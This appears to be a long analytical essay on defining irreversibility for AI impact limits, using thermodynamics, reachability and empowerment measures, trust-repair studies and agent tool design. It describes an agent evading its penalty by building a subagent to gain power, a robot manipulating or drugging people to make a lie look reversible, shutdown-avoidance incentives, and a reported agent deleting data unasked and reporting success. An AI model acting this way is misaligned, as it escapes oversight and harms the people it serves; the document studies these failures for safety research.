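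Someone with such pistons can also fool an observer who doesn't know there are two kinds of argon. The observer sees heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work while the argon seems unchanged, which the second law forbids. Jaynes therefore states the law more cautiously, saying that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it.

Dieks (2018), in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, reports a consensus that the thermodynamic version of the paradox is not mysterious. Two gases either can be separated or can't, so a jump in the entropy of mixing is unsurprising. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) takes entropy to measure ignorance instead of disorder, and uses this to relate what someone knows about the gases to the work they can extract.

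### The bucket in joules per kelvin

The general formula for the entropy of mixing is

ΔS = −nR [ f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f) ]

where f is the fraction of the molecules that came from one side. It also works for liquids whose molecules attract each other about equally, so it applies to Armstrong's bucket. Ten litres of water are about 555 moles, and a pool of 50,000 litres holds about 2.8 million. If the bucket's molecules count as a separate kind, f is about 0.0002 and the kick produces about 44,000 joules per kelvin. If all water molecules count as alike, it produces none.

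The salts lie in between. If the bucket contains two grams of table salt per litre and the pool one gram, evening out this difference produces only about 1.1 joules per kelvin of entropy. The last column of the table shows how long the 100-watt household robot would have to run to produce the same amount.

| What counts as a difference | Entropy of mixing | Equivalent running time |
|---|---|---|
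| The amount of water | 0 | None |
| The concentration of salt | About 1.1 J/K | 3 seconds |
| Which molecules came from the bucket | About 44,000 J/K | 37 hours |

The kick is the same in every row. The figures also don't reflect how much the differences matter in practice, since the salts a factory depends on hardly count.

The figure of 44,000 assumes that the bucket's molecules can be told apart from the pool's, for example because they contain a rare isotope of oxygen. Ordinary bathwater has no such difference, and Jaynes points out that nobody can separate identical molecules without having followed each one's entire path. So the entropy of mixing for the husband's bathwater is zero, although his widow can never get it back. If the water did contain the isotope, a separation plant could in principle recover it from the pool, using at least 13 million joules of work at room temperature.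 A penalty on entropy production would therefore apply only to the mixing that can be undone, when it should apply to the mixing that can't.

### Maxwell's demon

The differences someone can exploit depend on their abilities. In 1867 Maxwell imagined an extreme case, a tiny being that watches the molecules in a box of gas and operates a door in a partition. By letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, it makes one side hotter and the other colder without doing any work. Maxwell thought the only thing stopping people from doing the same was that they were too clumsy to handle individual molecules.

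The philosopher of physics David Wallace makes this dependence on abilities explicit in *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* (2014). On his view, thermodynamics works out which changes someone can bring about in a system with a fixed list of operations, such as moving a piston or bringing two objects into contact, rather than describing what the system does when left alone.

Adding an operation to the list can have a large effect. Suppose a box contains a single molecule, and someone can find out which half it is in without doing any work. They slide a piston into the empty half, which also takes no work. The molecule then does work by pushing the piston back out, and heat from the surroundings replaces the energy it loses. By repeating the cycle, they could apparently turn any amount of heat into work.

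The trick stops working if the observer's memory counts as part of the system. Each measurement uses up a blank memory cell, and by Landauer's principle, clearing the cell takes at least as much work as the cycle gained. Robertson and Prunkl (2023) note in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* that some philosophers dispute the proofs of this principle, but that nobody expects such a device to solve the energy crisis.

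In *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, Wallace (2023) distinguishes two kinds of demon. The first kind can lower entropy as defined by someone with cruder tools. Such demons exist. For example, anyone who can handle two isotopes of chlorine separately is a demon to someone who can't. In spin-echo experiments, the magnetic spins of atomic nuclei appear to settle into equilibrium, but a well-timed pulse returns them to their original arrangement. The second kind could power the electricity grid with heat from the air. Wallace argues that the basic laws of motion prevent any agent from doing this repeatedly, however precise its control.

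Some physical limits apply to every agent, whatever its abilities. They are hard to use as a basis for an impact limit because they concern how much work an agent can get from heat, which has little to do with whether a vase is intact.

### Means and ends

Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔcs*, whose title uses an abbreviation of Maxwell's for "thermo-dynamics", includes the available means in the definition of entropy. Let M be the set of manipulations that someone can carry out. A manipulation that takes a system from state a to state b may draw heat Qᵢ from surroundings at temperature Tᵢ. The entropy difference between the states is

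S_M(a → b) = the highest value of Σ Qᵢ/Tᵢ for any manipulation in M that leads from a to b

Strictly, this quantity is a least upper bound, since there may be no single best manipulation. For a round trip from a to b and back, the second law requires the total to be zero or less. The total is zero if the change is perfectly reversible, so how far it falls below zero shows how irreversible the change is for someone with the given means.

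For example, suppose a gas at 300 kelvin absorbs at most 270 joules of heat when someone expands it with a crude piston, and gives off at least 330 joules when they compress it again. Divided by the temperature, these amounts add up to 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 joules per kelvin over the round trip. With a better piston, the figures might be 297 and 303 joules, which would reduce the shortfall from 0.2 to 0.02 joules per kelvin. Adding manipulations to M can never increase the shortfall, because the existing options remain available.

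Myrvold denies that this makes entropy subjective. People choose which variables to manipulate, but "nature chooses the response to those manipulations". Robertson and Prunkl compare entropy to the time between two events in special relativity, which depends on how the observer is moving. Everyone can still agree on what that time is for a particular observer.

A defender of physical measures can therefore answer Armstrong that irreversibility depends on the tools people have, not on what they want. Suppose the bathwater's owner wants the original molecules back, while a factory manager wants only the right salts. If both have the same pumps, filters and membranes, they should calculate the same entropy for the kick. If the manager then buys a membrane that separates isotopes, their answers may differ, even though their goals haven't changed.

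Basing the limit on available means is a good reply to the claim that only preferences can determine which differences count, because a list of tools can determine that too. It also removes some false alarms. Myrvold discusses paint, whose pigment particles may all contain slightly different numbers of atoms. Removing a partition from a can of paint doesn't raise its entropy, because nobody has a tool that sorts the particles by such small differences. The limit could therefore let a robot stir the paint without asking whether anyone cares about the particles.

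But people can separate far more things than they would want to protect. A well-equipped laboratory can sort isotopes and pick out single grains of pollen. A limit that protected every difference the laboratory could exploit might forbid a robot to open a window. To avoid this, someone has to leave most differences out. Jaynes points out that physicists can do so even after whifnium is discovered, because they can go on treating argon as one gas if they don't use the new pistons. They choose which differences to include according to their purposes, from among those their tools can exploit.

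A rule that Hobson suggested in reply to Armstrong has the same problem. It says that an action and its reversal should make no difference "worth tracking" in the robot's model of the world, but whether something is worth tracking depends on what the model is for.

Means-relative entropy can also miss something that matters. No tool can pick out the bathwater's molecules, so a limit based on tools doesn't protect them, however much the owner cares about them. The distinction between means and ends therefore supports the objectivity of entropy better than it supports using entropy to limit impact.

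### An agent that can undo more

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent itself can do, so a penalty based on either can shrink as the agent becomes more capable.

An example room has only two states, an intact vase and a broken one. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, and the penalty is the loss of relative reachability when the vase breaks.

| What the agent can do | Penalty for breaking the vase |
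|---|---|
| It can't mend the vase | 0.5 |
| It can mend the vase in 1,000 steps | 0.32 |
| It can mend the vase in 10 steps | 0.005 |

The penalty falls to a hundredth of its original value, but the people in the house are no better at mending vases than before. If they switch the robot off, the vase stays broken. It may stay broken even if they leave the robot on, because the penalty depends on whether the robot could mend the vase, not whether it will.

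A robot's repair skill makes damage less serious if people can tell the robot to make the repair, since its skill then adds to their own means of repair. But the limit is meant for a robot with the wrong goal, which may not do as they ask.

The designer could instead base the limit on what people can restore with a fixed set of tools. The penalty would then no longer shrink as the agent became more capable. Software developers already face a similar choice. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by what the "recovery mechanisms available to the acting principal" can restore. For a household robot, the designer would have to choose whether the standard is what the residents, a local repair shop or a museum's conservation department could restore. Myrvold's definition works with any of these, and even with manipulations that no human could carry out.

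Protecting people's power to pursue their goals can also conflict with what they want. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it would end nearly all of the person's power. A robot that values long-term human power and gives enough weight to the future hands over the pill only if it expects that the person most probably won't take it, so someone who wants the pill is less likely to get it.

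### Handing the work to a subagent

An agent may also be able to keep its own abilities constant while a subagent, a second agent that it builds, gains power on its behalf. Armstrong describes this loophole in the post *Appendix*.

The example is set in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The agent earns a reward when a robot is on the button. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport from then on. Teleporting represents the kind of power that an impact limit should prevent an agent from gaining.

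The penalty tracks one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. An agent two moves from a glowing square needs three turns to reach the button, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the goal is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. If the agent moves one step closer, the goal is worth 0.81, and the agent is penalized for the increase. So far the limit works as intended, because a penalty with enough weight makes the agent zigzag along the corridor to always stay two moves from the nearest glowing square.

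Now suppose the agent can build a second robot from nearby materials. The agent stays two moves from a glowing square throughout, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. The new robot steps on the glowing square and teleports to the blue button while the agent does nothing, so the agent's penalty under the stepwise baseline remains zero. This plan works better for the agent if walking to the blue button would take at least three turns longer than building the robot.

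Penalizing losses as well as gains doesn't help here, because the subagent can promise to teleport the first agent to the red button in two turns if the first agent ever asks. This promise keeps the auxiliary goal at about the same value, even though the first agent never asks.

In the comments, Turner agreed that an agent can make the formal measure of its power differ from the power it actually has, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, but considered it a flaw in the design of the measure, not a sign that the designer has to specify human values. Armstrong thought the problem might be worse than the example suggests, because the subagent may need to be restrained only in its first action.

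One possible fix is to penalize increases in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal instead of an auxiliary goal. The agent then can't avoid the penalty by making gains that affect only its own goal. However, it may be able to program the subagent so that the agent's prospects are equally good whether it continues building or pauses for a turn. The stepwise comparison would then show no gain.

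Penalties for lost ability are harder to evade when they use the inaction baseline. If the agent has to give a subagent its only set of legs, it can't reach anything itself, so it incurs a penalty unless the subagent still obeys it. The penalty protects the agent's options but doesn't stop the agent and subagent from gaining power together.

The loophole exists because the measure refers to one particular agent. Fagan's energy footprint avoids this because it also counts what a subagent does. A measure of human power avoids it too, because a person who loses the only key to a building is locked out whichever robot took it. The loophole is therefore a reason to measure effects on the world or on people rather than what the agent itself can still do.

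### A year or a millennium

Any test of whether someone can undo a change also needs a time limit. Myrvold illustrates this with immortal ants crawling towards a hill one metre high. With unlimited time, every ant that moves in the right direction reaches the top, however slow it is, while an ant that stands still gains no height. After an hour, however, an ant's height depends smoothly on its speed.

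The same reasoning helps explain the Gibbs paradox. The more similar two gases are, the longer it takes to separate them to a given degree. With unlimited time, any exploitable difference is enough to separate them, but someone who has only a day may have to treat two very similar gases as one.

Working slowly also reduces dissipation. Wallace shows in *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* that if someone changes a system slowly enough to keep it close to equilibrium, the extra entropy shrinks at least as fast as the time taken grows. Taking ten times as long produces at most about a tenth as much extra entropy. The same change can therefore be nearly reversible or wasteful, depending on how quickly the operator makes it.

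Mixed gases can also separate by chance, without anyone intervening, if given enough time, as Gibbs recognised. If ten molecules rearranged themselves at random once a second, they would all be back in their original halves about every 17 minutes. For a hundred molecules, the average wait would be about 4 × 10²² years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A designer who sets no time limit on recovery could therefore end up treating even a mixed gas as recoverable.

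In reachability measures, the discount factor γ acts as the time limit. The table shows the deviation 1 − γᴺ for a change that takes N days to undo, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss).

| Time needed to undo the change | γ = 0.99 per day | γ = 0.9999 per day | γ = 0.999999 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 0.07 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| A year | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| A century | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
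| A millennium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Under the first discount factor, losing something for a year counts almost as much as losing it forever, while under the third, losing it for a century hardly counts. All three values look close to 1, and an engineer might choose between them to speed up training.

Whether damage can be repaired also depends on when the repair starts. Someone can often wash ink out of a shirt if they start within a few minutes, but not a week later. A limit based only on how long the washing takes would ignore this, so the designer also has to decide how soon to assume people will notice the damage and be free to repair it.

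Knowing how quickly something recovers doesn't determine which time limit to use. If a robot cuts down an old oak, another can grow in its place in a century or two. A forestry service that plans over centuries might call this reversible, while someone who used to sit in the tree's shade would not, even if they agree on how fast oaks grow.

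## Deaths, trust and information: where physical measures and human losses part

A death is irreversible on any timescale, unlike the felling of an oak. Many people would also call burning the only copy of a manuscript or betraying a friend irreversible. Losses like these are the most important ones for an impact limit to prevent, so they are a good test of the physical measures.

### A kettle, a terabyte and a person

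The table gives the entropy that several events produce, for surroundings at 300 kelvin.

| Event | Assumptions | Entropy in J/K |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing a litre of water to the boil | Electric kettle, water at 20 °C, no heat lost | 1,000 |
| Erasing a terabyte, theoretical minimum | 8 × 10¹² bits, k ln 2 for each | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Erasing a terabyte on a hard drive | 6 watts, 150 megabytes per second | 130 |
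| Burning a book | 500 grams of paper, 16 megajoules per kilogram | 27,000 |
| Decay of a human body | 15 kg of fat and 11 kg of protein | 2.6 million |
| Forty more years of someone's life | 100 watts, as for a person at rest | 420 million |

The kettle produces about thirteen trillion times as much entropy as Landauer's principle requires for erasing the terabyte. An ordinary hard drive produces far more than that minimum, but still less than the kettle, and the amount is the same whether it overwrites the last recordings of a dead language or an empty disk. An entropy budget that allows a robot to make tea therefore also allows it to erase a terabyte of data, however valuable.

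A penalty on entropy production can reward an agent for killing someone. As the body decays, its fat and protein release about 780 million joules, which produces entropy. But the death also ends the entropy production of a living person, who at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat and so produces 0.33 joules per kelvin every second. After about three months, the death has prevented as much entropy production as the decay has caused. After a year, the total is about 8 million joules per kelvin lower than if the person had lived, so a penalty proportional to the extra entropy compared with doing nothing is negative.

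The food a dead person would have eaten produces the same entropy when it rots or feeds someone else, but fuel that nobody burns stays in the ground. The world burns about 2,000 watts of coal, oil and gas per person. If each death saves that much fuel, the bonus begins in less than five days. The designer could remove the bonus by counting only increases in entropy, but a killing would then carry no penalty once the savings outweighed the decay.

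Even the 2.6 million joules per kelvin has little to do with the loss of a life, since nearly all of it comes from the energy stored in fat and protein. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) cites an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms gives a living cell. That is 46 million bits, which at k ln 2 each come to 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per kelvin. For 70 kilograms of bacteria, the total is about 31 joules per kelvin, roughly the entropy increase from bringing two tablespoons of water to a boil.

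Relative reachability does count a death as a loss, because no robot can bring anyone back. The size of the loss depends on how many states the model distinguishes. Suppose a person will walk to any of 100 squares when asked, and a clock can show any of 720 different minutes. If the robot kills the person, 100 of every 101 states become unreachable, a loss of 0.990. Smashing the clock counts as a slightly larger loss, 0.999, because it makes 720 of every 721 states unreachable.

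A dead person's empowerment is 0 bits, so a penalty on lost human empowerment counts death as a total loss. A patient under anaesthetic also has 0 bits for the next two hours, so the time horizon has to be longer than any operation the robot might assist with. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining individuals' power, two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0 when ξ is 1. If one of them dies and the sum then covers only the living, the total rises to 1, so the designer has to keep the dead in the sum.

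### Copies, ashes and secrets

Erasing a file does little harm if someone has a backup, but it heats the drive by the same amount whether or not a backup exists. A measure can distinguish these cases only if it accounts for what is stored on other drives.

Burning a book raises a similar problem. A long book contains about a million characters, or eight million bits, and by Landauer's principle erasing them produces at least 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per kelvin of entropy. The fire produces 27,000 joules per kelvin. The text accounts for less than one part in 10²⁰ of that, and burning the same weight of blank paper would produce almost exactly the same amount.

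In one sense the fire doesn't destroy the text. The laws governing individual particles also work backwards, so the exact state of the smoke, ash and escaping light would in principle determine what was on every page. Nobody can measure that state, and some of the light has already left the Earth. If losing information means merging distinct states, as Fagan proposes, the size of the loss depends on which distinctions count. Fagan expects the system's own dynamics to determine this, so two letters count as distinct because ink stays where it is. But by that test the pattern of fibres in blank paper would also count, since the fibres stay where they are too, and nobody minds losing that pattern.

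Relative reachability rightly assigns a small penalty for erasing a file when a second drive holds a copy, because the robot can copy it back. But the penalty is also small when the robot erases the only copy. The measure uses the best policy for reaching each state, and the best policy for restoring the file is to write exactly the bits it contained. The penalty therefore depends on how long the robot would take to write the file if it already knew the contents.

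Moldovan and Abbeel's agent with two maps suggests a fix, because its plan for getting home had to work whichever map was correct. Suppose a robot must likewise be able to restore an archive without knowing what was in it. Its chance of guessing even 1,000 random bits is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so destroying the only copy counts as an almost total loss, while destroying one copy among many still counts as a small one.

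This version gets both cases right, but it gives the same protection to a terabyte of static from a broken sensor, because nobody can reconstruct the static either. A robot that is never allowed to lose unrecoverable bits would soon run out of storage, so the designer needs a way to tell which bits matter.

A leak creates the opposite problem, because it destroys nothing. Suppose a robot posts a patient's diagnosis on a public website. The original file is still there, and the extra copies take almost no energy to make. If the model records only files, the robot can return to the earlier state by deleting the post. But deleting it can't restore the state in which only the doctor and the patient knew the diagnosis, and the model represents that loss only if it also records who knows what.

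The second model seems better, but it also penalizes teaching. A child who has learned to read can't choose to unlearn it, just as a neighbour who has read the diagnosis can't choose to forget it. Counting bits doesn't measure the harm either. A leaked password may contain as many bits as a leaked diagnosis, but the password's owner can change it in a minute.

### Information that a system needs to survive

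Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a physical way to distinguish information that matters from the rest. They define syntactic information as any statistical connection between a system and its environment, and semantic information as the part of it that the system needs to keep existing.

To find it, they compare two versions of the same world. In the first, the system starts with the information it actually has. In the second, they scramble the connection, so that the system's internal state no longer matches its surroundings. They then let both versions run for a time τ and calculate

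ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

S is the system's final entropy, which measures how widely its possible states have spread. Living things have to keep their entropy low, so a positive ΔV means the information helped the system survive.

For example, a rock in a field crumbles no faster if someone swaps it with a rock from another field, so over a year ΔV is close to zero. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would also hold up about as well over the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter will probably starve if it is moved to a different forest, so its memory of the hiding places has a high value.

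ΔV measures the combined value of all the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count the meaningful bits by scrambling as much of the information as they can without reducing the system's chances of survival, then measuring what is left. Suppose an animal knows which of two places holds food and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. It has 1,001 bits of syntactic information but one bit of semantic information.

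They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five squares and knows which one contains food, which is 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat from a neighbouring square, so it doesn't need to distinguish the middle three, and only 1.37 of those bits are semantic.

The method also explains why heat is a poor guide to the importance of information. If a hamburger containing a million joules is equally likely to be in either of two places, an animal that lacks the one bit locating it loses 500,000 joules on average. Acquiring that bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

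Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of meaningful information improves on counting bits, because a limit based on it could protect a map to a well and ignore the sensor static without anyone having to say what they wanted. But someone must still decide whose survival matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the system, the timescale, the range of starting conditions and the viability function, which is the formula for how well the system is surviving. The map to the well is meaningful if the system is a village, but if the system is the robot, the meaningful information might include the location of its charger and its off switch.

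They reply that nearly every goal requires its owner to continue existing, so survival is far less arbitrary than a goal picked by an outside observer. They also suggest choosing the system and timescale that give the most semantic information, which might identify agents automatically. That would make the choice more objective but wouldn't restrict it to people. A bacterium that swims towards food also has semantic information, so a limit that protected all such information would also protect bacteria that cause infections.

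Survival is also a poor substitute for what people value. The owner of a wedding album will probably live just as long if a robot burns it, so the photographs contain no semantic information for the owner's survival. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the same individual survives, or that anyone does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They could instead use the probability that the system stays in a set of viable states, but they consider it extremely difficult to specify that set, even for *E. coli*.

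### What a lie adds to a broken promise

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, used a game with 262 participants, mostly students, to test whether broken trust is as hard to repair as people often suggest.

In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, the amount tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner was fictional. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants learned what the partner had decided even in rounds when they kept the money.

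Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a handwritten note with the lie that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 from then on, both, or neither. All eight resulting groups saw the partner make the same choices.

Trust recovered well when participants received no lies or later messages. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's choices to estimate where passing would level off. They estimated that participants who had not been lied to would eventually pass the money about 89% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had, even though the partner had otherwise behaved in exactly the same way towards both groups.

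A promise sped up the recovery of trust if there had been no lie. It raised passing in the third round by 58 percentage points, though the advantage had nearly disappeared by the sixth. After a lie, the same promise had almost no immediate effect. An apology alone made no significant difference in either case. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, compares the case without a lie to a friend who forgets to return a rented film, and the case with a lie to a friend who falsely claims to have returned it.

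The study's data can't establish its claim that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. The 89% and 52% figures are extrapolations from four rounds of good behaviour. The participants were strangers to their partner, with no friendship to lose or to fall back on. They also kept seeing how the partner behaved, whereas in ordinary life someone who has been cheated often leaves and never sees how the other person behaves afterwards.

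Later experiments also found that trust recovers only partly in the short run. The table shows average trust, or the change in the amount of money participants handed over.

| Experiment | Before | After the violation | After the repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to deliver building materials, then apologises | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Drone gives its human teammate wrong advice | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
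| Partner in a money game returns too little, then more | – | Down 20.6 | Up 10.8 | 53% |

The first row comes from *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), the second from *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, and the third from *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*. In the money game, transfers kept rising by about 1.3 units per round after the initial jump. At that rate, the remaining gap would close in about nine more rounds. The violations in these experiments were failures, bad advice and low returns, so the results are better evidence of how fast trust recovers than of the added effect of a lie.

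*How Can I Trust You Again?* surveyed people after a romantic betrayal, which is closer to what most people mean by lost trust. On average they had regained only about one point of trust on the rating scale, but individuals differed widely. Recovery was greater where the partner had shown remorse, which suggests that the ineffective apology in the money game may not be typical. But this is a correlation, and a partner may find it easier to show remorse to someone who is already forgiving them.

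### Adding memories to the state

Breaking a promise changes almost nothing physical, so a model that lists only objects leaves it out. Relative reachability can still penalize lost trust if the designer thinks to include people's minds in the model. Suppose the model records whether someone trusts the robot, and suppose, loosely borrowing Schweitzer and colleagues' figure, that after a lie there is a 37% chance that nothing the robot does can restore that trust. The lie then gets a penalty of 0.37/2, or about 0.19, compared with 0.5 for breaking a vase.

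A single yes-or-no entry for trust is probably too simple. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language models played eleven games with a partner whose work they could check. The models checked more, and for longer, after two failures in a row than after two failures further apart. Two failures also left one model less suspicious when they followed three reliable games than when they came at the start. The state would therefore have to include the order of events as well as their number.

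But if the state includes everything people remember, almost everything the robot does becomes irreversible. If it says good morning to someone, it can't restore the earlier state, at least until they forget the greeting. This is the sneeze problem again, with memories in place of air molecules. To avoid it, someone has to decide which memories count.

A robot could also make a lie look reversible by manipulating the victim. *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* reports that people are more likely to trust again after an apology and good behaviour if they believe that moral character can change. A simple message was enough to give participants either this belief or its opposite. A robot could therefore lower its penalty by telling people that everyone deserves a second chance before lying to them. If it had a drug that erased recent memories, it could bring the penalty close to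 zero.

### How institutions decide that something is gone

Climate scientists, economists and conservationists have had to define irreversibility for practical decisions, and they too rely on timescales, costs and values. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which the idea played a substantial part. About three quarters of the articles did not define it.

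The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has changed its definition of an irreversible change. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, it is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If a fire destroys a forest in a week and the forest needs 80 years to grow back, the loss is irreversible under the older definition, but reversible under the newer one for anyone concerned with the next few centuries. On that same time scale, the loss of an ice sheet that takes 10,000 years to melt and 10,000 to form again is reversible under the older definition and irreversible under the newer one.

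Both definitions count only natural recovery. An impact limit that did the same would avoid one weakness of reachability, since its penalty wouldn't shrink as the robot learned to repair more. However, it would count both a broken vase and a shuffled library as irreversible, because neither recovers naturally.

Someone still has to choose the timescale. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential studies that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also separate changes that are irreversible relative to a timescale from terminal ones, such as extinction. The two can occur together when glaciers melt. The glaciers may return on a geological timescale, but species that died out when the ice melted won't, so calling the whole change reversible would imply that those species are dispensable.

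Climate scientists also have a practical answer to the sneeze problem. In one definition that Buhr and colleagues quote, part of the Earth system has recovered if its average state lies within the normal variability of a world where the disturbance never happened. This doesn't require the same storms on the same days. An impact limit could use a similar tolerance, but a tolerance based on averages can miss individual deaths. If a robot kills one person in a city of a million, the city's death rate stays well within its normal variability.

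Economists instead assign a monetary cost to irreversibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to build in a wild area, when nobody can undo the development and people will later learn more about the area's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would earn 1 in the first decade and 6 afterwards. If the valley stays wild, it will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and people will know which after ten years.

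Building now is worth 7, and never building is worth 5 on average. Waiting ten years is worth 8, because people can then keep the valley if it is worth 10 or build the dam, which is then worth 6, if it isn't. Being able to decide later has an option value of 2, compared with having to build the dam after ten years whatever people learn. If people already knew that the valley was worth 5, they would build the dam whenever they decided, and the option value would be zero. The dam is equally permanent in both cases, so how much its permanence matters depends on what people value and what they expect to learn. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's agent keeps its options open until its designer reveals the true goal, for much the same reason.

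Whether an altered ecosystem can be restored also often depends on money and public support, according to a discussion cited by Buhr and colleagues. They also cite the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III's maxim that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that they can't put it back "if we later wish". Because the maxim refers to wishes people might have in the future, it protects things that nobody currently wants.

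Buhr and colleagues conclude that irreversibility has become a "thick concept" in environmental research, the philosophical term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel" or "brave". They contrast this with thermodynamics, where the word is neutral. An engineer who reads in environmental research that a change is irreversible and applies a thermodynamic formula may therefore be measuring something other than what the researchers meant.

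Even the definition of death leaves room for judgement. In most American states, a person is legally dead once either their heartbeat and breathing or all brain functions have irreversibly stopped. In some organ donations, doctors declare death a few minutes after the heart stops, when resuscitation might still restart it. They justify this on the grounds that the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. A reachability measure would still count the patient as recoverable, because it includes anything someone could do, even if nobody will do it.

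### Seven cases and four measures

The table applies four measures to the cases above and to two harmless changes that nobody can completely undo. The entropy column compares the world with one where the robot does nothing. The reachability column uses relative reachability as Krakovna and colleagues defined it, without the repair for lost archives. The empowerment column is for the person affected, and the attainable utility column is for the robot.

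| What the robot does | Entropy | Reachability | Empowerment | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boils a litre of water | High, at 1,000 J/K | Close to zero, since the tap has more cold water | No loss | Close to zero, since few goals need that litre |
| Kills someone | Negative within months | High, but a clock can score higher | Total loss | Depends on whether the person helped or hindered the robot |
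| Erases the only copy of an archive | Tiny | Low, since some policy would write the same bits | Little loss, since the owner can still write anything | Low, if the calculation assumes the robot knows the text |
| Erases one copy of many | Tiny | Low, since the robot can copy another | No loss | Low |
| Leaks a diagnosis | Tiny | High if the model records who knows | A loss only if others now restrict what the patient can do | Close to zero, unless the robot's goals need the secret |
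| Lies and breaks a promise | Tiny | High if the model records memories, lower if it records only trust | Little loss, since the victim can do nearly everything they could before | High if the robot needs the victim's help |
| Teaches a child to read | Tiny | High if the model records what the child knows | A gain | Low, unless the child can now help the robot |

The entropy column has its highest figure for the kettle and its lowest for the killing, an order that no penalty weight can correct.

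Empowerment gives the best result for the killing and is the only measure that counts the reading lesson as a gain. It does badly on the archive because it measures what the owner can do, and losing a grandmother's letters doesn't reduce the owner's ability to write letters. Subjective empowerment, which depends on what people believe their actions will achieve, would register more of the loss if the archive contained instructions, but it would still register nothing for the letters.

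Attainable utility gives its most worrying result for the killing. It penalizes the robot if the victim used to open doors for it, because the robot can now achieve less, and also if the victim was about to switch it off, because the robot can now achieve more. But the penalty is zero if the victim was a stranger who had no effect on any of the robot's auxiliary goals.

The same measure handles lies surprisingly well. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, a lie raised passing in the second round by 35 percentage points, so a successful liar can obtain more than before. The measure penalizes this gain, so a robot could be penalized once when its lie wins the victim's help and again when the broken promise loses it. A robot would not face these penalties for lying to someone whose help it will never need.

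## How software agents are told which actions can be undone

An agent that does office work acts only through software tools, such as commands for sending email or deleting files. To keep it from doing irreversible damage, engineers can write down how to undo what each tool does. They then treat reversibility as a property of each action and don't need a general measure of it.

The list also stays short where exact relative reachability becomes unmanageable, because "delete file" needs only one entry however many files there are.

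### Four classes and a cost principle

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. For example, an agent has already emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue. What the change costs depends on what the agent has done so far, so they sort actions into four classes:

- **No effect.** Reading a file or searching the web changes nothing.
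- **Reversible.** A second action exactly undoes the first, as when the agent deletes a file it has just created.
- **Compensable.** Nothing exactly undoes the action, but a further step leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. The agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a booking for a fee.
- **Irreversible.** No compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a payment that has settled and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

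The idea of compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and pairing each short transaction with another that counteracts its effects.

Zhai and colleagues then state a cost principle for actions that conflict with a new instruction. An action with no effect costs nothing to undo, and a reversible action costs as much to undo as its inverse costs to perform. A compensable action has a cost that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. After an irreversible action, the agent can't fully carry out the new instruction. A more capable model doesn't lower these costs, since it still can't unsend an email, but better tools can, such as a payment service that lets the sender cancel a payment.

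The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the principle is hard to dispute but limited to what happens after the agent has acted. A better model could still reduce the damage by asking first, and current models have room to improve. In a test described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

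To test their approach, Zhai and colleagues had a language-model agent plan events, arrange travel and publish reports with simulated tools. Right after the agent's first compensable action, the user gave an instruction that conflicted with that action. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, returns to the point just before that action and continues from there. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

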